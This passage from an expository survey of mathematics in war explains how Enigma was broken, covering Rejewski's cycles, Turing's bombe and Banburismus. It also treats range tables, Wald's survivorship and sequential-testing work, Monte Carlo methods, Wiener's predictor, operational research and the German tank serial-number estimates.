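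Rejewski could therefore recover *A* by writing the reverse of one cycle beneath its partner, in the right alignment, and reading off the swaps. The ten-letter cycles above can be aligned in 10 ways and the two-letter cycles in 2, so there are 20 candidates for *A*. There are 27 for *B* and 13 for *C*, which makes 7,020 combinations.

Some lazy operators used triple letters as keys, which helped him choose between the possible alignments of the cycles. Suppose he guessed that the message beginning *xqr gve* had the key *jjj*. Then *A* swaps *x* with *j*, which fixes the alignment of the ten-letter cycles and gives the other nine swaps in them, including *n* with *p* and *e* with *z*. Doing the same for *B* and *C* shows that a message beginning *nfa qqb* had the key *ppp* and one beginning *eug imf* had *zzz*. A wrong guess would have been unlikely to produce two more triple-letter keys.

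### What the French documents added

Rejewski now knew all six substitutions, but he still needed the wiring of the rotors. He could write each substitution as an equation with three unknowns: the plugboard, the right-hand rotor, and everything to the left of that rotor, which he treated as a single permutation. He never found out whether the six equations were enough to determine all three.

In December 1932 French intelligence supplied photographs of the German key tables for September and October 1932. According to Copeland's *Enigma*, they came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher branch. The tables gave the plugboard connections for each day. With these known, Rejewski could eliminate another unknown by algebra and solve for the rotor's wiring. He also had to guess how the plugboard was wired to the first rotor, and he correctly tried alphabetical order. Dillwyn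 Knox, the British codebreaker working on the same problem, had a similar method by 1939 but had never made that guess. The Germans regularly changed the order of the rotors as a precaution, which put each rotor in the right-hand slot for some time and so allowed Rejewski to work out the wiring of all three.

He later called the documents the "decisive factor". He did see a way to manage without them, by finding two days with the same rotor setting but different plugboards. There were 105,456 possible settings, so by the birthday effect, which is also used in Pollard's method, a matching pair should turn up within several hundred days. But he described the rest of the calculation as long and its success as theoretical, so in practice the espionage may have been necessary.

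### From 100 billion plugboards to a card index

Once the Poles knew the wiring, they had to find each day's settings. Six cables can connect a plugboard in about 100 billion ways, but Rejewski's cycles allowed the Poles to ignore these connections in the first stage of the search.

The plugboard acts once as the current enters the machine and once, in reverse, as it leaves. In the product *AD*, the plugboard at the end of *A* cancels the plugboard at the start of *D*, so it remains only at the two outer ends, where it just renames letters. If an extra cable swapped *a* with *k*, the cycle (axt) in *BE* would become (kxt) and (k) would become (a), but the cycle lengths would stay the same.

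The cycle lengths therefore depend only on the rotors. Three rotors can be arranged in 6 orders and 26³ = 17,576 positions, which gives 105,456 settings. Rejewski's team built a device called the cyclometer from two linked sets of rotors, one three steps ahead of the other. Switching on one lamp lit all the lamps in its cycle and the partner cycle, and the team counted them. They catalogued the results for every setting. After that, they could look up a day's pattern, which combined the cycle lengths for *AD* (10, 10, 2, 2, 1, 1 in the example above) with those for *BE* and *CF*. The catalogue gave them the rotor order and position, and they found the plugboard settings by comparing letters. In early 1938 the bureau was reading about three-quarters of the Enigma messages that it intercepted.

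That September most German units began to let operators choose a new starting position for each message, which made the catalogue useless. But operators still typed the message key twice, and Henryk Zygalski exploited this with stacks of perforated sheets, and Rejewski with an electromechanical machine, the *bomba*. In December the Germans added two more rotors to choose from, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles worked out the new wiring but could not build enough equipment, and they read army and air force messages on only about one day in ten. They told British and French codebreakers everything they had learned on 25 July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion.

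### The bombe and its contradictions

Knox warned at that meeting that the Germans might stop doubling the message key at any moment. Alan Turing, who joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park when war broke out, designed a machine, the bombe, that did not depend on the doubling. It started from a crib, a guess at part of the message text. German weather stations, for instance, tended to begin their reports the same way every day. To place the crib, a codebreaker slid it along the cipher text and rejected any position where a letter lined up with itself, because Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself.

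One of Turing's examples uses as its crib a German phrase meaning "no additions to preliminary report". When the crib is lined up with the encrypted message, *E* is paired with *A* at position 5, *I* with *A* at position 23, and *E* with *I* at position 10. These pairs form a loop from *E* to *A* to *I* and back to *E*. The bombe tested loops like this one.

1. Choose a rotor setting, and guess that the plugboard swaps *E* with, say, *T*. Then *T* enters the rotors at position 5. If the rotors turn *T* into *K*, the plugboard must swap *K* with *A*.
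2. At position 23 the machine swaps *A* with *I*, so *K* goes into the rotors. If *W* comes out, the plugboard must swap *W* with *I*.
3. At position 10 the machine swaps *I* with *E*, so the rotors must turn *W* back into *T*. If they give any other letter, *E* would have two partners on the plugboard, which is impossible.

A contradiction rules out *T* as *E*'s partner at that rotor setting. If all 26 guesses fail, the setting is wrong. Turing tested the guesses together by feeding the letter that came out of the loop back in as a new guess. At a wrong setting, current usually spread to all 26 letters. At the right setting, *E*'s true partner always led back to itself, so current starting from any other letter could not reach it. The bombe stopped at any setting where some letters had no current.

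A wrong guess has about a 1 in 26 chance of surviving one loop. With three loops, 26 guesses and 17,576 positions, that gives roughly 26 false stops for each rotor order, few enough to check by hand. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, then noticed that the bombe was not using the fact that if *E* is *T*'s partner, *T* is also *E*'s. His "diagonal board" wired this into the machine, so that each deduction produced a second one and the bombe could work with fewer loops, or none if the crib was long enough.

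The first bombe arrived in March 1940 and the first with a diagonal board in August. The Germans dropped the doubled key in May, and from then until August Bletchley depended on careless operators, such as those who barely turned their rotors between messages. Reading the traffic during those months also helped later, because codebreakers could find good cribs only if they were already reading messages. By the autumn of 1943 they were deciphering about 84,000 Enigma messages a month.

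### Evidence in decibans

In June 1941 Bletchley still had only five bombes. The German navy chose its three rotors from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible orders, and testing a crib against all of them took a lot of machine time. Turing had a statistical method for eliminating many of the orders before using the bombes.

Turing explained how to weigh evidence for a theory in a wartime paper, later declassified and published as *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015). Using Bayes' theorem, a codebreaker starts with the odds that the theory is true. When new evidence arrives, the codebreaker works out how likely it would be if the theory were true and if it were false, then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two. Since a codebreaker may have thousands of such factors to multiply, Turing added their logarithms instead. A ban of evidence multiplies the odds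 by 10, and a deciban, a tenth of a ban, by about 1.26. The word "ban" comes from Banbury, the town where printers made the sheets for the method, which Bletchley called Banburismus.

Simpson (2010), in *Bayes at Bletchley Park*, works through the main application. Two messages share two of their three rotor settings, and the codebreaker wants to find the third. She slides one message along the other, trying 50 alignments. At the correct alignment, the machine has enciphered both letters in each column the same way, so the cipher letters match whenever the original letters do. With German naval text, this happened about once in 17 letters, because some letters are much more common than others. At a wrong alignment, letters match by chance once in 26.

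| Event | Probability if aligned | Probability if not | Factor | Score in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters match | 1/17 | 1/26 | 1.53 | +1.85 |
| Letters differ | 16/17 | 25/26 | 0.979 | −0.09 |

Suppose an alignment has an overlap of 32 letters, of which 7 match and 25 differ. The matches add 12.9 decibans and the differences subtract 2.3, for a total of 10.6, which multiplies the odds by 11.5. Only one of the 50 alignments is right, so the odds began at 1 to 49 and are now about 1 to 4.3. The alignment is still probably wrong, even though seven matches is several times the number expected by chance.

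Single matches are rather poor evidence. A correct alignment yields on average only about 0.02 decibans of evidence per letter, or some 5 decibans over an overlap of 250 letters. It takes about 17 decibans to raise odds of 1 to 49 to evens. Turing's fuller theory therefore gave extra weight to runs of matches. Two messages that both contain the word *convoy* at the same place will agree for six letters in a row, which almost never happens by accident.

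The alignments helped codebreakers identify the right-hand rotor. Each of the first five rotors had a notch at a different letter, which determined when it moved its neighbour. Sale explains in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* that if the evidence showed no such movement in a certain range, codebreakers could exclude the rotors that would have caused one. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which American statisticians used in wartime inspection, accumulates evidence in much the same way.

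Simpson led a team that applied the same reasoning to JN 25, the main Japanese naval cipher. Its senders replaced words with five-digit groups and then added numbers from a secret table. To test a guess at one of those numbers, clerks subtracted it from a column of cipher groups and looked at the results. A wrong guess would produce any particular valid group only 3 times in 100,000, so finding a common code group was strong evidence for the guess. The mathematicians converted this evidence into two-digit scores, and clerks with no mathematical training added them up.

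### The German mathematicians

Germany had mathematical talent in its cipher bureaux. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, traced dozens of mathematicians who worked there, three of whom later became presidents of the German Mathematical Society. Their account relies largely on postwar Allied interrogations, and little more than a name survives for some of these people.

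Ernst Witt, an algebraist at Hamburg, broke a cipher in which clerks of the Polish government-in-exile laid a stencil over a sheet of numbers. He also built a device to speed up the work. Oswald Teichmüller, the most famous mathematician of the group, spent only a short time in the armed forces' bureau. He and a colleague tried and failed to read American diplomatic messages in the summer of 1941. Teichmüller then insisted on returning to his army unit and died on the Eastern Front in 1943.

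Other German mathematicians had more effect. Wolfgang Franz broke the US State Department's strip cipher. Hans-Peter Luzius, an insurance mathematician, and his colleague Friedrich Steinberg broke the US Army's M-94 cipher device in 1942, after which the Germans could read 70 to 80 per cent of its traffic, and 10 to 20 per cent of the traffic from its successor, the M-209. The German navy's bureau had many successes against British naval ciphers with hardly any trained mathematicians, so not all wartime codebreaking needed them.

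The Germans did much worse at protecting their own messages. Most of their mathematicians arrived in 1940 or later, and the work was split among six rival organisations that cooperated little. After the conquest of Poland, three newcomers, two of them from insurance companies, examined Enigma and soon found the weakness that Rejewski had exploited for years, the doubled message key. The army stopped doubling the key in May 1940 because of their warning. Later warnings met more resistance. Walter Fricke, an astronomer who designed army ciphers, told his interrogators that he and his colleagues never saw how the army used their systems. When they reported in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers could be broken, the signals staff replied that Germany had won every battle so far using them. Bletchley's mathematicians, by contrast, worked alongside the people who intercepted and used the messages,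 and from late 1941 they had Winston Churchill's backing for almost any resources they wanted.

### How much did codebreaking shorten the war?

The usual estimate, that codebreaking shortened the war by some two years, comes from F. H. Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence. According to Copeland, Hinsley argued that without Bletchley's work German submarines might have dominated the Atlantic, and that the Allies might then have had to put off the Normandy landings from 1944 to 1946. A popular account, *Bletchley Park, Allied Code-Breaking Center*, attributes to the official historian an estimate of one to four years and the view that the Allies would have won anyway.

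The argument is plausible for the Atlantic, but it assumes that little else would have changed. The Allies could have moved more ships and aircraft to convoy protection, Soviet armies were advancing from the east, and the United States had atomic bombs by the summer of 1945. Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, dates the heyday of Enigma intelligence from late 1942, after El Alamein and Stalingrad, when the Allies were at last strong enough to use it. He also cites a British intelligence officer in the desert war who judged that the army's own radio interception was usually more valuable in battle than Enigma. Codebreaking very probably shortened the war, but nobody can say with much confidence whether by months or years.

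Klima and Sigmon (2022) argue in *The Polish Cryptanalysis of Enigma* that the British and American work might have taken much longer without the Polish contribution. Copeland thinks Bletchley might not have learned the rotor wiring until May 1940, when British forces captured machines in Norway. That suggests a delay of about ten months, but the real loss could have been greater. By May the Germans had stopped enciphering each message key twice, and the codebreakers would have had no earlier decrypts from which to collect cribs.

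Secrecy kept these questions out of public view for almost thirty years. An account that Rejewski wrote in 1942 went into an archive. The first books to bring the story to a wide audience appeared in 1973 and 1974, and Britain did not release Turing's treatise on Enigma until 1996. Even Welchman, who ran the section working on German army and air force Enigma, did not realise how much his work had depended on Rejewski's until 1981, just before his memoir went to press. Yet his section's secret history, *The History of Hut 6*, recorded that the Poles had supplied a reconstructed Enigma. The appendix on the Polish work in the first volume of the British official history was so inaccurate that a later volume replaced it entirely.

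The German codebreakers' work became known even later. Allied interrogators never told their prisoners that Enigma had been broken, and most of the German mathematicians said little about their war work after returning to their universities. Many of their British counterparts stayed on in what became GCHQ and could say nothing. Popular accounts are still out of date. Bowley's 2026 editorial for the IMA describes a large team at Bletchley Park under "Professor Alan Turing" and does not mention the Poles. Turing led the naval Enigma section, and "Prof" was only his nickname.

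## What has mathematics done for weapons and military operations?

British mathematicians did almost no codebreaking in the First World War, which officials still left to linguists and classicists. *Planes and pacifism* (Barrow-Green, 2007) describes how they worked instead on aircraft and anti-aircraft guns.

### Range tables

A range table, or firing table, shows how far a particular gun will fire a particular shell at each angle of elevation. It also lists corrections for wind, air temperature, the weight of the shell and sometimes the rotation of the earth. In 1914 armies calculated trajectories by the method of the Italian ballistician Francesco Siacci, which worked for guns raised no more than 15 degrees. According to the US Army Ballistic Research Laboratories' history, *Ballisticians in War and Peace*, the First World War soon made this method obsolete. Artillery now fired steeply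 over its own infantry, and anti-aircraft guns fired at up to 85 degrees, through air that thinned as the shell rose. Anti-aircraft gunners also needed to know where the shell would be at every moment, because a time fuze had to burst it near the target. For a target 11,000 feet up and 5,500 yards away, one British chart gave an elevation of 40 degrees, about six degrees above the line of sight, and a fuze setting of 13.9.

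Bullynck (2015), in *Programming men and machines*, gives the equations behind such tables. If *x* is the distance travelled, *y* the height and *g* the pull of gravity, then

*x*″ = −*F x*′ and *y*″ = −*F y*′ − *g*.

Here *F* is the effect of air resistance, which depends on the shell's speed and shape and on the air density at its height. Ballisticians knew only from firing trials how resistance varied with speed, and they had no exact solution to the equations.

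They could, however, follow the shell in short steps. Suppose it leaves the gun at 300 metres per second horizontally and 400 vertically, and *F* starts at 0.1. In the first second, air resistance takes 30 off the horizontal speed, while air resistance and gravity together take 50 off the vertical speed. That leaves 270 and 350. The shell is now slower and about 375 metres up, so *F* has fallen to about 0.085 (if resistance grows with the square of the speed). The first guess used too large an *F*, so the person doing the sums, then called a computer, repeats the step with average values and gets 274 and 355. The computer keeps repeating the step until the figures stop changing, then moves on to the next second.

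Forest Ray Moulton, an astronomer who headed the US Army's ballistics branch, introduced a method of this kind in 1918. Staff who knew little mathematics could use it because army manuals reduced it to looking up and adding logarithms. If a new shell had different air resistance, the staff followed the same procedure with a new resistance table.

Oswald Veblen, a Princeton geometer, ran the firing trials at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland from January 1918. Observers in towers along thirty miles of Chesapeake Bay marked the splashes. His section reported on more than 10,000 shots and produced more than thirty firing tables. The mathematician Joseph Ritt was in charge of the human computers, according to MacTutor's *Oswald Veblen*.

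Gilbert Bliss produced the section's most original mathematics. Every table needed corrections for many small disturbances, and computing a new trajectory for each took too long. Bliss found a second set of equations, the adjoint system, which the computers had to solve only once per trajectory. The solution showed how far a disturbance at each moment of the flight would move the point of fall, so the correction for any pattern of wind became a weighted sum. Weather forecasters and aircraft designers now use adjoint equations to avoid the same kind of repeated calculation.

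In Britain, J. E. Littlewood, Hardy's long-time collaborator, joined the army's Ballistic Office at about the end of 1915. Littlewood (1968) recalled in *A Ballistic Paradox* that people there thought step-by-step calculation far too laborious and relied on approximate formulas, some of them accurate to 0.1 per cent at 25 degrees. In 1917–18 the office urgently needed a range table for an aeroplane gun that could fire in any direction. Littlewood (1986) explains in *Littlewood's Miscellany* that if two constants in the equations were equal, a shot fired straight down would move exactly like a weight on a spring. The constants were not quite equal, but he could adjust them within the permitted error, so the office read the downward path off a table of sines and finished in about two-thirds of the usual time.

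Other British groups did calculate step by step. The physiologist A. V. Hill assembled an anti-aircraft team near Portsmouth, which Hardy had refused to join. The statistician Karl Pearson and his staff in London computed the team's charts and tables from January 1917 until March 1918 (Barrow-Green 2015, *Anti-Aircraft Guns All Day Long*). They gave fuze times to a hundredth of a second, but Hill admitted that this precision was only to satisfy superiors who thought it necessary.

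The tables' usefulness is uncertain. Officers in France told Hill that Pearson's charts were invaluable, but Hill conceded in 1918 that anti-aircraft guns had "not done much up to date". Armies were slow to see what mathematicians could offer. According to the National Academies' *World War I and the National Academy of Sciences/National Research Council*, the official US committee on mathematics had found no war work to do as a committee by the time its chairman reported. In 1915 Jules Haag, a French professor of mechanics who was overseeing an ammunition workshop, complained that his superiors saw him as a computing machine. According to Aubin's *I'm Just a Mathematician* (2010), Haag then published a paper on bomb trajectories in an open journal, and within weeks the head of the navy's proving ground at Gâvre, who read the journal regularly, asked for him.

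Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup think nobody would claim that mathematics decided the First World War, and the record of the range tables supports them. Mathematics mattered more to aircraft in the long run. G. H. Bryan's 1911 equations for the motion of an aeroplane let designers calculate in advance whether an aircraft would be stable, and engineers still use them with only small changes in notation.

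### The aircraft that did not return

Abraham Wald, a statistician who had left Austria after the Nazi takeover, worked at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. Many textbooks repeat a story in which officers showed him a diagram of the bullet holes in returning bombers and proposed to armour the places with the most holes. Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because bombers hit there had not returned.

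No good evidence supports the scene, and the picture of a bomber covered in red dots that usually accompanies the story is a modern illustration. The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* identifies only two sources on this work: a couple of vague mentions in the memoirs of W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group's research, and Wald's own memoranda. Only one of the eight memoranda deals with the vulnerability of different parts of an aircraft. Five deal with the harder problem of estimating an aircraft's chance of surviving a given number of hits when only the surviving aircraft can be inspected.

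Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the memoranda, uses an example with 400 aircraft. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 60 return with between one and five hits, and 20 are lost. Wald assumes that only hits bring aircraft down and, in the simplest version, that an aircraft has the same chance *q* of surviving each one. Of the aircraft due to take two hits, a fraction *q*² will then come home, so dividing the number that came home by *q*² recovers the original number. Doing this for every row has to give a total of 80, the 60 damaged survivors plus the 20 losses:

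32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80.

The solution is *q* = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the aircraft down.

| Hits | Aircraft that returned | Aircraft due to take this many hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Total | 60 | 80 |

The same reasoning, with Bayes' theorem, applies to parts of the aircraft. Suppose that the engines make up 20 per cent of the area exposed to fire but have only 10 per cent of the holes in survivors. The chance of surviving a hit to the engines is then 0.851 × 10/20, or about 43 per cent. So the textbook story has the right logic, but it leaves out the need to know where hits would land if none were fatal. Without that information, a lack of holes might only mean that gunners rarely hit that part.

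According to JTCG/ME, a joint US armed forces group on the effectiveness of munitions, formal work on aircraft vulnerability began before Wald's, at Aberdeen shortly after the First World War. Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from Korea and Vietnam. It is unknown whether his method changed the armour on any aircraft in the Second World War.

### When to stop testing

Wald's other contribution had a much clearer effect. In 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained to Wallis that the navy often continued long ammunition trials after any experienced officer could see the result. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that a test that could stop early might need fewer rounds, and took the problem to Wald.

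His answer was the sequential probability ratio test. After testing each item, an inspector divides the probability of the results so far if the batch is bad by their probability if it is good. The inspector rejects the batch if this ratio reaches an upper threshold, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise tests another item.

The thresholds depend only on the error rates that the inspector will tolerate. Suppose that the test may reject a good batch 5 per cent of the time and accept a bad one 10 per cent of the time, so that it rejects bad batches 90 per cent of the time. If *A* is the upper threshold, every run of results that ends in rejection is at least *A* times as likely with a bad batch as with a good one. Adding up the probabilities of all such runs shows that 0.90 is at least *A* × 0.05, so *A* can be at most 18, and Wald used that value. The same argument applied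 to acceptance gives a lower threshold of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

Suppose a good batch has 5 per cent defective items and a bad one 20 per cent. Each defective item multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each sound one by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842. Three defectives at the start take the ratio to 64, and the inspector rejects the batch. Fourteen sound items in a row take it below 0.105, and the inspector accepts. A fixed-size test would need 38 items to keep within the same error rates, whereas the sequential test needs a little over 20 on average when the batch is good. The thresholds are about +12.6 and −9.8 decibans, the unit Turing used at Bletchley Park.

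Thousands of wartime plants used the method, apparently with great success. Inspectors could use it without knowing the theory, by plotting their results on a chart with two sloping lines and stopping when the plot crossed one. Justifying the method mathematically was harder, but in 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer items on average, whether the batch is good or bad.

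### The atomic bomb and Monte Carlo

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a uranium bomb would need little enough material to be practical. Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup call this a "back-of-an-envelope" discovery, but it persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously.

Advanced mathematics was probably indispensable to building the atomic bomb, because experiments could not answer all the questions about shock waves before the first test. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had worked on logic and quantum mechanics, was one of many people who supplied this mathematics. He became a consultant to the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 and was an authority on shock waves, whose equations rarely have exact solutions. His calculations helped convince the laboratory to pursue an approach it had given little priority, and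 he encouraged it to use punched-card machines for the numerical work.

He also studied the effects of blast, and in May 1945 he served on the committee that listed Japanese cities to attack, with Kyoto and Hiroshima at the top. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, removed Kyoto because of its cultural importance, which the calculations did not include.

Monte Carlo simulation came out of weapons work just after the Second World War. In 1946 Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, was recovering from an illness and wondered how often a game of solitaire could be won. Counting all the possibilities was impractical, but he could estimate the answer by playing a hundred games and counting the wins. Ulam realised that the same method would work for neutrons, the particles that sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron may scatter, escape or split a nucleus, each with a known probability.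 A computer can simulate thousands of neutrons, using random numbers to choose what happens to each one at every stage, and count the outcomes. Von Neumann set out a detailed plan in 1947, and the first calculations ran the following year on ENIAC, an electronic computer that the army had commissioned to produce firing tables.

The method is crude but reliable. If the true probability of an outcome is 30 per cent, a thousand trials will typically give an answer within about 1.5 percentage points. Making the answer ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many trials. This rule holds however many variables the problem has, whereas a grid covering every combination of their values soon becomes impossibly large as variables are added.

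At Aberdeen, F. G. King used a "lotto method", with a physical model and random numbers drawn by hand, to estimate the chance that a large warhead would bring down an aeroplane. Juncosa and Young (1953) moved the procedure to a computer in *A Mathematical Formulation for ORDVAC Computation of the Probability of Kill*. At von Neumann's suggestion, they represented the aeroplane as several ellipsoids, whose geometry a machine could handle.

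Some of the mathematics was older and had no military origin. The Russian mathematician A. A. Markov had studied, as pure mathematics, chains of random events in which each event depends only on the one before. He illustrated them with sequences of letters in a text. Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup note that the Manhattan Project found his processes useful for describing nuclear reactions. Hospitals now use Monte Carlo calculations to plan radiotherapy, and banks use them to price options.

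### Wiener's predictor

A shell might take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, which would fly about two kilometres in that time. From late 1940, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later refused military work, and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to predict where the bomber would go. They treated its path as a random process whose statistical properties stay the same over time. Wiener then worked out how to weight past observations, which contained tracking errors, to minimise the average squared error of the forecast.

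Suppose, as a simplified example, that an aircraft's deviation from a straight course has a correlation of 0.8 with its deviation one second later, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor every second. The best forecast for one second ahead is 0.8 times the present deviation, and its average squared error is 36 per cent of that from always guessing zero. For 20 seconds ahead the factor is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, so the best forecast is hardly better than assuming that the aircraft will be back on the straight course.

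In 1942 Wiener tested his method on recorded flights and found no substantial improvement over simpler methods, and the project ended. The Allied guns that shot down large numbers of V-1 flying bombs in 1944 used a simpler predictor from Bell Telephone Laboratories, together with radar and a fuze that detonated the shell near its target. A V-1 flew straight at a steady speed, so plain extrapolation worked well, and good measurements mattered more than the best theory of prediction.

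The theory was more successful in civilian life. Wiener's secret report appeared as a book in 1949. Geophysicists searching for oil used its methods to clean up echoes from underground rock, and engineers still use Wiener filters to remove noise from sound and images. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a version that updates its estimate with each new measurement and works even when the statistics of the signal and noise change over time. The Apollo spacecraft used it to navigate, and satellite-navigation receivers and guided missiles use it now.

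### Soviet and German mathematicians

Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet probabilist, had independently published much of the theory of prediction by 1941. During the war he studied artillery fire, including when gunners should scatter their shots on purpose. Suppose three shells share an aiming error that is equally likely to be 20 metres short, zero or 20 metres over, and a shell hits if it lands within 10 metres of the target. If the gunners aim all three at the target, they get three hits one time in three and otherwise none. If they aim one shell 20 metres short, one at the target and one 20 metres over, they get exactly one hit every time. The average is one hit either way. Scattering is therefore better if one hit destroys the target, but worse if it takes three.

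Soviet spies obtained much of the design of the first American bomb, but mathematicians still had to check the figures. The thermonuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1953 required new calculations. Andrei Tikhonov and Alexander Samarskii did many of these, at first without electronic computers. They divided the equations among dozens of people who worked in parallel with desk calculators, as Moulton's staff had done on a smaller scale in 1918. In the 1950s, questions from air force officers about how best to steer an aircraft led Lev Pontryagin, a topologist, to his maximum principle, a general rule for finding the best control of a moving system. Engineers use it for spacecraft, and economists use it for problems of growth. Little is known in the West about how the Soviet military organised this research, but Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup think that it kept civil and military work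 further apart than Western countries did.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics and drove out many of Germany's best mathematicians. Some of them, or colleagues who left with them, later worked for the Allies. The mathematicians who remained did competent and sometimes excellent work, particularly in aerodynamics. A computing institute at Darmstadt under Alwin Walther calculated trajectories for the V-2 rocket. The rocket was a great technical achievement, but it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, and it killed thousands of civilians without changing the course of the war. In 1944 the SS set up a mathematics section at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, where prisoners did the calculations.

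As in codebreaking, German organisation came late. In 1944 the mathematician Wilhelm Süss founded an institute at Oberwolfach in the Black Forest, now one of the world's best-known centres for pure mathematics. Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup argue that he planned it for military research. In his plan, as they describe it, a small group close to the military would turn military problems into mathematics and pass them to well-connected colleagues. These colleagues would divide the problems into questions that other mathematicians might take up for their own interest, perhaps without knowing where they came from. The answers would return along the same chain. The war ended before Oberwolfach could work this way, but Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup believe that an American centre in Wisconsin later did.

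### Simple mathematics and good data

The best-known British operational research used little more than arithmetic. The physicist Patrick Blackett's team at the Admiralty examined the records of Atlantic convoys, which the navy had preferred to keep small. Convoys averaging 32 ships lost about 2.5 per cent of their ships, while those averaging 54 lost about 1.1 per cent. Submarines sank roughly the same number of ships per convoy whatever its size, on average less than one, so the navy could reduce losses by sending fewer, larger convoys. Larger convoys were also easier to guard, because the perimeter grew more slowly than the number of ships inside it. Economists' estimates of German tank production from serial numbers also relied more on careful records than on deep theorems.

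Simple mathematics can also mislead when the data are poor. In 1914 the engineer F. W. Lanchester argued that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If each side loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the other, five ships should beat four equally good ones and have √(5² − 4²) = 3 left. Lanchester applied this to Trafalgar, with 40 British ships against 46. If 32 of the British ships fought half the enemy fleet while the other eight held off the rest, the British strength would be 32² + 8² = 1,088 against 23² + 23² = 1,058, a narrow advantage. But those ship numbers come from Nelson's plan. In the actual battle, 27 British ships beat 33 and lost none, a result the formula cannot explain without allowing for the skill of the crews.

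Recent public accounts from defence laboratories mostly concern practical statistics and modelling. Emma Bowley's editorial in *Mathematics Today* (2026) traces today's operational research in the Ministry of Defence back to Blackett. One example is Nira Chamberlain's modelling of cost against capability for the design of the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth*. The harder mathematics in the editorial is in the aerodynamics of new aircraft and in radar, where analysts infer an object from the signal it reflects. Bowley also expects mathematicians to test how well AI models perform before the forces rely on them, and to develop safeguards. But Bowley cannot discuss the job in detail, and such accounts presumably leave out most work on weapons.

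## Why do states want econometrics and mathematical economics?

Econometrics uses statistical methods to estimate and test economic relationships from data. Governments use it to work out what a rival can produce and to predict the effects of a tax or an embargo. Mathematical economics also helps them allocate their own scarce ships, steel and fuel.

In the early years of the Second World War, Allied intelligence on German industry was poor. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) reports that analysts extrapolated from prewar output or worked back from the equipment that German divisions should have had. Reports from secret sources and prisoners could support almost any figure for a given factory, so analysts chose whatever seemed reasonable, which after the German victories in Poland and France meant very high figures. In early 1943 the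 Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to study the serial numbers on captured equipment instead.

### Counting tanks from serial numbers

Imagine that an army numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that its enemy captures four of them, numbered 14, 23, 41 and 60. At least 60 tanks exist, and probably more, because the enemy is unlikely to have captured the very last one. The gaps between the numbers suggest how many more. Up to 60 there are 56 numbers that the enemy has not seen, spread over four gaps, which makes 14 per gap. A further gap of 14 above the highest number gives an estimate of 74. In general, if *m* is the highest of *k* captured numbers, the estimate is

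*N* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

If the captured tanks are a random sample, every gap has the same expected length, including the one above the highest number, so the estimate is right on average. With 74 tanks, the highest of four random numbers averages 60. A single estimate can still be far off. Even if the army had 125 tanks, all four captured tanks would have numbers no higher than 60 about 5 per cent of the time. With 20 captured tanks, the typical error falls to about 5 per cent.

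German tank chassis numbers, however, had gaps. Each manufacturer received blocks of numbers, and each new model started at a fresh hundred, which left unused numbers at the top of many blocks. The formula would have counted these as tanks. The analysts found the gaps by looking at the last two digits. Among Mark II tanks, 42 per cent of the sample fell in the first quarter of a hundred and only 10 per cent in the last, whereas an unbroken series would have put about 25 per cent in each. They corrected their estimates for the gaps and later turned to gearboxes, which were numbered in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank.

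Some of the work resembled codebreaking. Tyres carried a letter for the month of manufacture, and the Phoenix company took its twelve letters from FONIX HAMBURG, its name and the city of its head office.

Shortly before the Normandy landings, Allied commanders heard rumours of large numbers of Panther tanks, but the analysts had only two Panthers to examine. They used the mould numbers on the wheels' rubber tyres. The highest number on about 20 tyres from one manufacturer was 77, so the formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. British wheel makers told them how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for replacements, the analysts estimated that Germany produced 270 Panthers in February 1944, and German records later showed that the figure was 276.

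Ruggles and Brodie also compared estimates of monthly output for all tanks with the records of the German armaments ministry.

| Month | Actual output in German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate by Allied intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the intelligence agencies because their figures date from August 1942, before the embassy had begun its analysis, so the statisticians had better data as well as a better method. But when the first tank report came out, the accepted estimate of Germany's total tank production was still about 40,000, while the serial numbers indicated no more than 14,000. For tyres, the agencies had estimated production at 900,000 or more a month, while the estimate from serial numbers was 175,500 and the true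 figure was about 186,100.

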